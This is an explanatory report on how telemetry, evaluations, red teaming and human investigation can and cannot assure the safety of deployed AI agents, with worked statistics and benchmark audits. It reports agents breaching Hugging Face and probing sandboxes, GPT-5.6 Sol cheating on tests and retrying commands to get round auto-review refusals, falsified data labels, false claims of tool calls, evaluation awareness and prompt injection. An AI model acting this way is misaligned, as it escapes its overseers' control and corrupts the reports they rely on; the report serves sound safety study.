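# Telemetry, evaluations, red teaming and human investigation as assurance for deployed AI agents: what each can and cannot establish

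## Agents, assurance and the four methods

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a web browser or an email account. Companies that build or run agents need reasons to trust them with real work. These come mostly from four sources: records of what the agents do, controlled tests, deliberate attempts to make the agents fail, and human investigations after something has gone wrong.

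A coding agent at a software company can edit the company's repository, install components from a package server and search the internet for documentation. An engineer asks it one evening to repair a failing build, and by morning the build passes. The agent's behaviour depends on the model, the permissions the company gave it, and the harness, which is the software, system prompt and tools through which a model acts as an agent. Before the agent does this every night unsupervised, someone has to explain why that is acceptable. They might say that the agent passed the developer's tests, or that nothing bad has happened yet. Those answers support different claims, and neither shows that the agent would not use an administrator password it happened to find.

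### Terms

Definitions of an agent differ on human oversight, which matters for assurance. The Singapore Consensus on research priorities for AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that plans, adapts as it goes and changes its environment "with little to no human oversight". *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of the field (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent as working "under explicit human oversight" and within security policies. The survey's definition includes oversight and policy compliance, which an operator still has to demonstrate, so the Singapore definition is safer to use.

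Deployment means putting an agent to real work, either for customers or inside the company that built it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines the post-deployment period as starting when a system enters "at least partial working operation", which seems to include internal use. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers first use their most capable models internally, without outside oversight. By 2026, that use included building new models and automating safety evaluation. A test that a developer runs before public release may therefore come well after deployment began.

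Assurance means giving justified confidence in a stated claim about a system's risk. The Singapore glossary's definition is broader, covering the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended, but requiring a stated claim gives engineers something to test. They can check that a coding agent cannot write to the customer database from the build machine, for example, but not that the agent "is safe". A safety case is a developer's argument that a system is safe enough, assembled from many such testable claims with the evidence and assumptions behind each.

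Internal telemetry consists of the records a developer or operator keeps of agents' actions, tool calls, reasoning and network activity, and the detectors that run on those records. Reasoning means the chain of thought, the text a model writes before or between its actions. The usefulness of telemetry depends on three quantities. Coverage is the share of agent activity that the operator records and examines. Recall is the share of real problems in the examined activity that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flags that are real problems.

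An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test that gives an agent set tasks and scores the result. For the coding agent, it might consist of two hundred broken builds, some with credentials that the agent could access. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, can make the score unreliable. Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or machines, for ways to make a system or its safeguards fail. Red teams keep changing the task until they find a failure, whereas an evaluation gives every model the same tasks.

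Human investigation is an inquiry led by people into what an agent did, why, and what allowed it. The extent to which people lead it varies. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026, two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers.

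That inquiry was also an external risk analysis, an assessment by people outside the developer. Their access can range from public documents to work on the developer's premises. Informal risk analysis means judging risk by argument and intuition, without a stated procedure that others could repeat.

Bengio and colleagues sort the methods by the stage of a system's life. They place evaluation under risk assessment, red teaming under verification during development, monitoring under control after deployment, and incident response under what they call societal resilience. They give investigation of past failures no section of its own and mention it mainly as a reason for keeping audit trails. The scheme suits a product with a release date better than it suits agents. They concede this in their companion report on agents, where they note that behaviour in use is hard to predict from earlier tests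 and that risks do not stay within one stage.

### Five claims that people run together

One concern might be that the coding agent will use a credential it finds on the build machine to reach systems outside its task. This concern involves at least five separate claims.

Capability is what an agent can do when it tries. In this example, the question is whether the agent could recognise the credential, work out what it opens and use it. If it clearly could not, most of the other worries no longer apply. Developers used to get a good deal of reassurance from such findings, but several now report that their evaluations no longer rule out "high" levels of risk in cyber and biological misuse. As that argument weakens, assurance depends more on the claims below.

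Propensity is how often an agent does something in given conditions when it could do otherwise. A model may be able to use the credential but almost never do so, or do so only after the permitted route to a working build has failed several times. A propensity figure is almost meaningless without the conditions it was measured under, which is one reason figures from different tests seldom agree.

Assurance also covers safeguards, which are measures outside the model's own training that prevent, detect or limit harm. It should establish, for example, whether the permission check would refuse the login, or whether a monitor would raise an alarm in time for anyone to act. A year without incidents does not establish either, because the safeguard may have worked or the agent may never have tested it.

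It can be hard to establish whether harm has already occurred, because the company may not have recorded it. Why it occurred is a separate question. An agent may have used the credential because training rewarded finished builds regardless of how the agent achieved them, because the prompt was ambiguous, or because an attacker planted an instruction in a package description. Each cause needs a different fix, but the log of the login could look the same in all three cases.

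An assessment now under way at OpenAI separates such claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes four claims that Apollo Research, a safety evaluation group, has agreed to examine over four months with a team of six. One is about cause: training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards. Another is about propensity: strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion. The third is about the past: models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The fourth is about safeguards: the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. None of these is directly about capability, although ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work as helping to decide whether models "could" covertly work against their developers' intentions. Apollo could confirm all four claims without establishing how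 much damage a model could do if it tried.

### Finding a failure and showing that there is none

One real failure, as opposed to a scoring error or false alarm, proves that the failure is possible, but only for the model, harness and conditions in which it happened. If the coding agent uses the stray credential once, the claim that it never does so is false, no matter how many nights pass without a repeat.

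Clean results are weaker evidence. Suppose the agent misuses a credential in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* test runs all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 10,000, a developer who does 1,000 test runs has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no misuse. A company that then runs the agent 100,000 times a month should expect ten misuses a month. From the same formula, the developer can conclude from a clean test only that *p* is below roughly 3/*n*, or 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At 100,000 runs a month, that is consistent with anything from zero to about 300 misuses.

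Even that bound assumes that test runs resemble real ones. An attacker does not draw inputs at random, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Bengio and colleagues write that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and that current tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. They give an example from April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect that GPT-4o had become so sycophantic that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. They also cite a public competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems already in production, which had presumably passed some form of testing.

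For some claims, assessors can avoid the asymmetry by arguing from how a system works instead of from samples of its behaviour. If the build machine has no network route to the customer database, the agent cannot reach the database from there however it behaves, provided the engineers have described the network correctly. Researchers hope to extend this approach to mathematical proofs about containment measures and the software around a model. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities judges that present methods cannot give such strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier models themselves.

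Measurement should continue after release because pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled environments, and an agent given the same task twice may produce different results. Rao and colleagues give three reasons to monitor deployed systems: to validate that they work reliably and as expected in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs and drift, and to identify unexpected consequences of putting them into new or changing settings. Operators can then use what they learn to improve the next round of tests. The report draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers, so it is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult but not to how often monitoring fails. Participants were still asking how monitoring differs from an audit, and they thought operators make too little use of the telemetry they already collect.

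### Why agents are harder to assure than chatbots

A chatbot produces text, and a person usually reviews it before it has any effect. An agent's actions often take effect without that review, or a person reviews them only hours later.

The most obvious difficulty in assessing agents is the length of their tasks. In November 2026 Anthropic argued, in a paper reported by Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. The problem is much greater for agents. If each step of a task is sound 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a 500-step task has about a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one bad step. Many bad steps are harmless, and agents correct some of them. But Qi and colleagues stress that a small early error can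 cascade into a high-impact action, so they want assessors to score the process as well as the final output. An engineer can't tell from a repaired build what the agent did at each step.

Agents also change systems that other people rely on. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. This may make a chatbot produce misleading text, but with an agent it may let the attacker run unauthorised code or steal data. In 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw of this type, EchoLeak, in its 365 Copilot assistant. A specially crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Testing a model only as a chatbot also does not establish how it will behave as an agent. The Singapore Consensus cites research showing that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same underlying model is when it runs as a chatbot.

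The coding agent may hand part of its work to other agents or interact with agents that belong to other firms. Agents that are each safe when tested alone can be unsafe together. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. Such failures often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, so evaluations and red teaming are weakest here. Record-keeping is also harder because the relevant logs may be split among several operators.

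A deployed agent can change after it is approved. The company may add a tool, widen a permission or move to a newer model, and the agent may carry memory from one session to the next. The Singapore companion report treats this as a distinct risk, because the agent may no longer behave as it did when it was approved. An evaluation result therefore applies to one configuration, and the report says evaluators should record the system version, environment, task and success criteria. It would also be sensible to set conditions under which assurance expires. For example, if the coding agent passed its tests without internet access, the result should lapse when it gains access.

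### Which method bears on which claim

In the table, "directly" means that the method observes the thing the claim is about, within the stated limit. "Indirectly" means that the claim follows from the observation only with an added assumption. The rows are not independent, because one cause can make several methods miss the same problem (a shared failure).

| Method | What the agent can do | What it tends to do | Whether safeguards would stop it | Whether harm has occurred | Why it occurred |
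|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal telemetry | Indirectly: recorded actions set a minimum | Directly, for the use that the operator records and examines | Indirectly: only attempts that happened put safeguards to the test | Directly, within coverage and recall | Indirectly: gives the sequence of events, which people must interpret |
| Evaluation | Directly, if the agent tries its best | Directly in test conditions; indirectly for real use | Directly, if the safeguard is part of the test | Not at all, unless the test itself did the harm | Indirectly: a rerun can check a suspected cause |
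| Red teaming | Indirectly: a successful attack may reveal an ability | Indirectly: finds conditions for a behaviour, not its frequency | Directly when an attack succeeds; indirectly when none does | Not at all, unless the exercise itself did the harm | Indirectly: can show that a suspected route works |
| Human investigation | Indirectly: shows what the agent managed in one case | Indirectly: a single case gives no rate | Directly, for the safeguards involved in that case | Directly, as far as surviving evidence reaches | Directly, though often with competing explanations |

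## What an evaluation score supports

An evaluation score measures how one model performed in one harness on one set of tasks. Developers use such scores to support broader claims, such as that an agent cannot yet carry out a serious cyberattack or that it almost never uses credentials outside its task. Getting from the score to the claim involves several choices, and a mistake in any of them can make the claim wrong even when the score looks normal.

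METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, is a convenient example because METR documents its choices in unusual detail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

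### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation should start from a threat model, which describes what harm could happen and what an agent would need to do to cause it. For the coding agent, the threat might be that it uses a stray credential to copy the customer database. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it considered whether the model could automate AI research or replicate itself outside anyone's control. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step up from its predecessor for those two threats. The estimate would not support a claim about the coding agent's use of stray credentials.

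Evaluators then choose tasks that need the relevant abilities. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. Each task needs an environment, which is the machine, files, accounts and network connections the agent works with. It also needs a harness, whose effect on behaviour the next section discusses. Faults in the environment or harness can be mistaken for faults in the model. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety checked its set-up for that coding benchmark by reproducing scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. It also documented its hardware and fixed several problems in the framework that ran the tests.

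The next step is elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability. METR does this on a small development set, where it picks a harness and corrects failures unrelated to ability. It then moves to a separate, larger test set to avoid tuning the harness to the tasks it scores. The agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and the amount of text it can process, for a total of about 1,000 runs. METR uses language models, keyword searches and people to look for runs in which the agent got credit without doing the task. Several reviewers then decide the final scores. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because tasks and infrastructure break.

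METR then fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h*, the chance is one half.

The last step is to infer a claim about risk from that number, and the score is only one input to that inference. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. A capability evaluation mainly helps with means. METR also used information about how the companies monitored their agents, and concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly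 robust, which no benchmark score could have established by itself.

### What a thousand clean runs leave open

If the coding agent never misuses a credential in 1,000 independent test runs, its misuse rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million deployed runs would include about 3,000 misuses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, the developer would need about three million runs without a misuse, roughly 3,000 times as many runs as METR does in a full time-horizon evaluation.

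The calculation assumes that each run is sampled independently from the mix of situations the agent will meet in deployment. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Misuse may cluster by task in the same way. If the 1,000 runs consist of 100 tasks with ten attempts each, and the task completely determines whether the agent misuses the credential, the developer has only 100 independent observations, and the bound rises to about 3 per cent, or 30,000 misuses in a million runs.

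Most cases will fall between these extremes. A standard approximation divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts at each task and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With ten attempts per task and a correlation of one half, 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 180 independent runs, and the bound is about 1.6 per cent. The developer would therefore usually learn more from adding different tasks than from repeating the same ones.

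A single fault can also spoil the entire sample. If the planted credential had expired, all 1,000 runs would come out clean whatever the agent tried. They could also come out clean because the model recognised the test. The bound applies only to misuse that the scorer would notice, so if the scorer catches only half of all cases, the bound on all misuse doubles to 0.6 per cent.

### Why weak elicitation gives a lower bound

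If an agent completes a task without cheating, it had the ability to do so in that set-up. If it fails, the cause may be the model, a badly written prompt, a missing tool or a limit that stopped the run too early. Evaluators can try more set-ups and keep the best score, but one they didn't try might have done better. The best result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, subject to the sampling error and scoring problems that affect any result.

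This matters most when a developer wants to rule a capability out. An agent's failure to exploit a server is evidence of inability only if someone made a serious effort to help it succeed, ideally as much effort as a capable attacker would make. Outside evaluators often need the developer's help to make that effort. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, access to the model's raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version of the model. Without such access, a low score partly reflects what the evaluator had to work with.

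A model might also underperform on purpose, and a better harness would not necessarily fix that. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions gave METR further confidence that its measurements were not misleading. This evidence is useful, but it depends on the model's reasoning being readable and OpenAI's answers being correct.

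Unlike capability results, propensity results can move in either direction as evaluators put more effort into improving an agent's performance. For example, a prompt change that improves performance may make the agent misuse credentials more often or less often. A developer who wants to know how often the agent misuses credentials in ordinary use should test the ordinary configuration, even if another one would score higher.

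### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different time horizons from the same runs. The model often cheated, which METR defines as raising its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some runs it obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same basic harness.

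| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

None of the three rules gives a clean measure of capability. Counting a run as a failure because the agent cheated can understate its ability, since it may have been able to do the task properly. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with work it did not do. Leaving such runs out removed all of METR's data on several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

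Whether to count cheating as success depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Cheating should not count towards a claim that the agent can do legitimate software work. But it may be the most informative evidence in the data when the claim is that the agent cannot break out of a restricted environment, since breaking out involves finding and exploiting flaws. The cheating rate also measures the agent's propensity to cheat, although METR believes that the prompt and the wording of the tasks can affect it.

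METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Those may be good reasons, but relying on them means that the time-horizon test contributed little. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

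METR took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents during internal use and OpenAI had passed them on, which suggested to METR that the monitoring would also catch more worrying tendencies. This inference is reasonable for equally visible behaviour but weaker for concealed behaviour, and METR warns that a future model with far fewer visible problems might have learned to evade detection. Evaluators cannot establish whether it has with tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

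Scoring rules also affect comparisons between models. CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok. The rates would not be exactly the same on METR's tasks, but if models differ there by anywhere near this much, a rule that counts cheating as failure will lower some models' scores far more than others', and a ranking may partly reflect the rule.

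A check of the final result can also miss some of an agent's failures. Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, tested agents in finance, healthcare and code generation over 23,500 turns. Some gave answers that looked fine but claimed to have logged or updated a record without calling the tool that would do so. Others gave answers that looked fine but had skipped required compliance checks. Bousetouane's company makes the testing tool used in the study, so his claims about its effectiveness need independent confirmation, but anyone with the trace can check whether an agent made a particular call.

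### Defective tasks

SWE-bench Verified was until recently a standard test of coding agents. It has 500 problems taken from public software projects. The agent receives a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its change satisfies hidden tests. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair could fail for using another name. In another, the description covered one bug while the tests covered three.

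The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set of 500. An agent that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so there was little room to measure real improvement. The audit also left out the problems that o3 solved reliably, where overly lenient tests would be more likely to turn up.

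OpenAI also found that models had seen test material during training, a problem known as contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included a detail from a later software release that the problem description did not clearly require. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description. Memorization could therefore raise an agent's score while bad tests lower it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

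OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken. A review assisted by AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and a review by human engineers identified 249. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so there may be more broken tasks among the rest.

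The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks can account for only about 70 points of that top score, and at least ten must have come from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete repairs. This was the problem human engineers chose most often for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agent-assisted review.

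Which defects matter depends on what the developer wants to show. Overly strict tests make an agent look less capable, which is dangerous if the developer is trying to rule a capability out. Lenient tests are worse if a company wants to know whether the coding agent's repairs work, because they can pass faulty ones. OpenAI uses capability results in safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework, so these errors can affect those decisions as well as leaderboard rankings.

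### Tests that are too easy or too short

Even a well-made test stops being informative when models solve nearly all of it. Fitting the curve behind METR's time horizon requires tasks the agent usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Without enough failures, many different curves fit the data about equally well.

METR tried to stay ahead of this by releasing a larger version of its suite in January 2026, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It also changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat. By the following month, METR (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. METR later warned that measurements above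 16 hours were unreliable.

The problem also occurs outside METR and on shorter tasks. The *Think Fast* suite measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on the suite between eight minutes and one hour, with the model close to saturating it.

A saturated test, one where agents pass nearly every task, can still show that a model is capable enough for the hardest tasks, but it gives no useful upper limit on the model's capability. A safety argument based on inability depends on that limit, so the developer has to find harder tests or base the argument on something else, such as safeguards.

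Longer tasks help only partly, because agents may be best at the tasks that computers can score easily. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff found none of these evaluations useful.

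Results from real work are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those taking four to eight. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for one kind of coding. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do on real research.

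He has a good case about everyday usefulness. METR itself reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their measured performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. But OpenAI's figures describe agents in ordinary use, where people may not have been trying to get the most out of them, so the figures don't set an upper limit on what an agent could do with better elicitation, or on a harmful task that is as well defined as a benchmark problem. Bengio and colleagues make closing the gap between tested and real-world reliability a research priority for agents.

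### Which repairs fix which problems

Reading transcripts mainly helps reviewers correct scores. They can find cheating, false claims of tool use and runs that ended because the environment broke. They can also see whether an agent failed because it lacked the ability or because it misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, which helps with elicitation. Because there are so many transcripts, evaluators increasingly have AI systems read them first. Bousetouane notes that model judges have known biases, including a preference for longer answers, so people still need to check a sample, including runs that the AI system did not flag.

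Human baselines address two other weaknesses. If a person completes a task with the same instructions and tools as the agent, the task is possible, and the person's time gives the score a scale that means something outside the benchmark. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times. These people are new to the task, so METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would need in their normal job. The engineer who maintains the coding agent's repository may need much less than two hours for a two-hour task in the suite.

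Held-out tasks, which evaluators do not publish, reduce contamination. OpenAI now argues for privately written tasks, and METR requires outside companies that run open-source models on its private tasks to retain no data. But keeping tasks private does not fix badly written tests, and it makes defects harder for outsiders to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified thoroughly because it had the problems, the tests and the reference repairs. If a benchmark's tasks are private, someone other than its creator needs to inspect them.

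Reporting uncertainty can keep people from relying too heavily on a score, though it does not remove these errors. A confidence interval usually covers only some of the sources of error. Under METR's standard scoring rule, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol had an upper end of 40 hours, below the estimates under both of the other rules. Readers who saw only that interval would have missed the largest source of uncertainty, which was the choice of scoring rule, so evaluators should publish the estimate under each defensible rule.

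## Whether agents behave in tests as they do in use

Even if a developer chooses sound tasks, scores them fairly and runs enough of them, they learn only how the agent behaved in the test. Suppose the coding agent left the planted credential alone in every run, where it had a fresh machine, a two-line system prompt and an hour to finish. At the company, it has a long prompt and a permission check, works on a repository that other people and agents are also editing, and keeps going until the build passes. The developer needs separate evidence to find out whether it would leave credentials alone there too.

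Tests are a better guide to an agent's capability in use than to its propensity, because an agent that breaks into a network in a test can break into others like it, though it is hard to know which networks are like it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and had no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But nobody helped the models, and AISI thought a larger budget might have improved their results.

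In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the simulated network, says the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also notes that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

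### Conditions that change behaviour

Propensity depends on many more features of the situation. Some of the best data come from the agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI afterwards reviewed millions of training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

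Models were also more likely to probe their sandbox, and eventually join the message board, the longer OpenAI let them work. Some runs allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's public products do, so the rates may overstate what customers would see. But impossible tasks also occur in ordinary work. If the package server is down, the coding agent may have no permitted way to repair the build, and an agent that runs all night has plenty of time to look for other ways.

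Most evaluations test an agent alone, although other agents can change what it does. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) let the agent find a simulated message board full of improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of samples and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. Astra engaged in 27 per cent and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to elicit this behaviour, so these are not rates to expect in use. OpenAI also acknowledges that its measurements leave out communication between agents working for the same user in the same harness, although it had already noticed such communication in internal testing.

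Developers often turn safeguards off in tests to see what the model would do without them. Such tests give little evidence of how much harm would get past the safeguards. To estimate that, OpenAI took recorded runs from the Hugging Face incident and applied auto-review, a safeguard in which a second model checks commands that need elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. A recording can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal, so OpenAI also started runs just after auto-review had refused a request. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never tried.

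### The effect of the harness and system prompt

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It ran the evaluation both with the lightweight system prompts it uses for research models and with a production harness and system prompt. The production prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. OpenAI found that the propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" in the production set-up.

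This is a preliminary result from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that its products were safer than the agents in the incident. OpenAI reports the figure without absolute rates or numbers of runs. It attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness for Codex, its coding agent, in another, so it is unclear which product the figure describes. The word "can" also suggests that the drop was smaller in some comparisons.

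Even so, a difference anywhere near this large would change how to read many published results. A model that compromises infrastructure in 20 per cent of runs with a bare harness might do so in only 0.2 per cent of runs in the product, in which case the test figure would overstate the product's rate a hundredfold.

The finding also limits how far a developer can rely on a low rate, because a company that builds its own agent on the same model may use neither the production harness nor the production prompt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used neither, and they reached real systems. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so an engineer who later shortens the prompt can't tell how much protection will remain.

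The effect of a prompt also varies by model and behaviour. OpenAI tested agents in realistic workplace applications with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to stop and ask the user for approval. It deliberately made the tasks ambiguous, so the comparisons are more useful than the absolute rates.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
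|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by a factor of five but barely changed Astra's overall rate, and Astra's rate of data exfiltration did not fall. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt that helps one model will help the next as much. Running the same tasks in both set-ups for every model would be better. The production result is closer to ordinary use, while the bare result gives some idea of what happens when the prompt is missing or the model stops following it.

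### Evaluation awareness

A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better because it expects someone to check its work, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Bengio and colleagues say this behaviour is now a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by searching the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. In a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the rate of such remarks rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent over one training run. A test that was informative early in training may therefore be much less informative by the end.

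More recent rates are higher, although they come from different tests. When Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra in 2026, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent.

Apollo also gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified them in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

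Let *r* be the measured rate of misbehaviour and *a* the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises the test, its rate in the remaining runs is *r*/(1 − *a*). For Astra's 0.17 per cent, with awareness at 50.6 per cent, this gives about 0.34 per cent. The awareness that Astra put into words could therefore only about halve the measured rate. If the model recognised 99 per cent of the tests, often without saying so, the rate in the remaining runs would be 17 per cent.

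The important question is how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that Astra controls the content of its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information there. If a future model mentioned testing less often, it would therefore be hard to tell whether it recognised fewer tests or just mentioned them less. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines models' propensity to distinguish evaluation from deployment as well as their ability to do so. Ability is the safer basis for judging a test, since a model that rarely comments on the difference may still be able to detect it.

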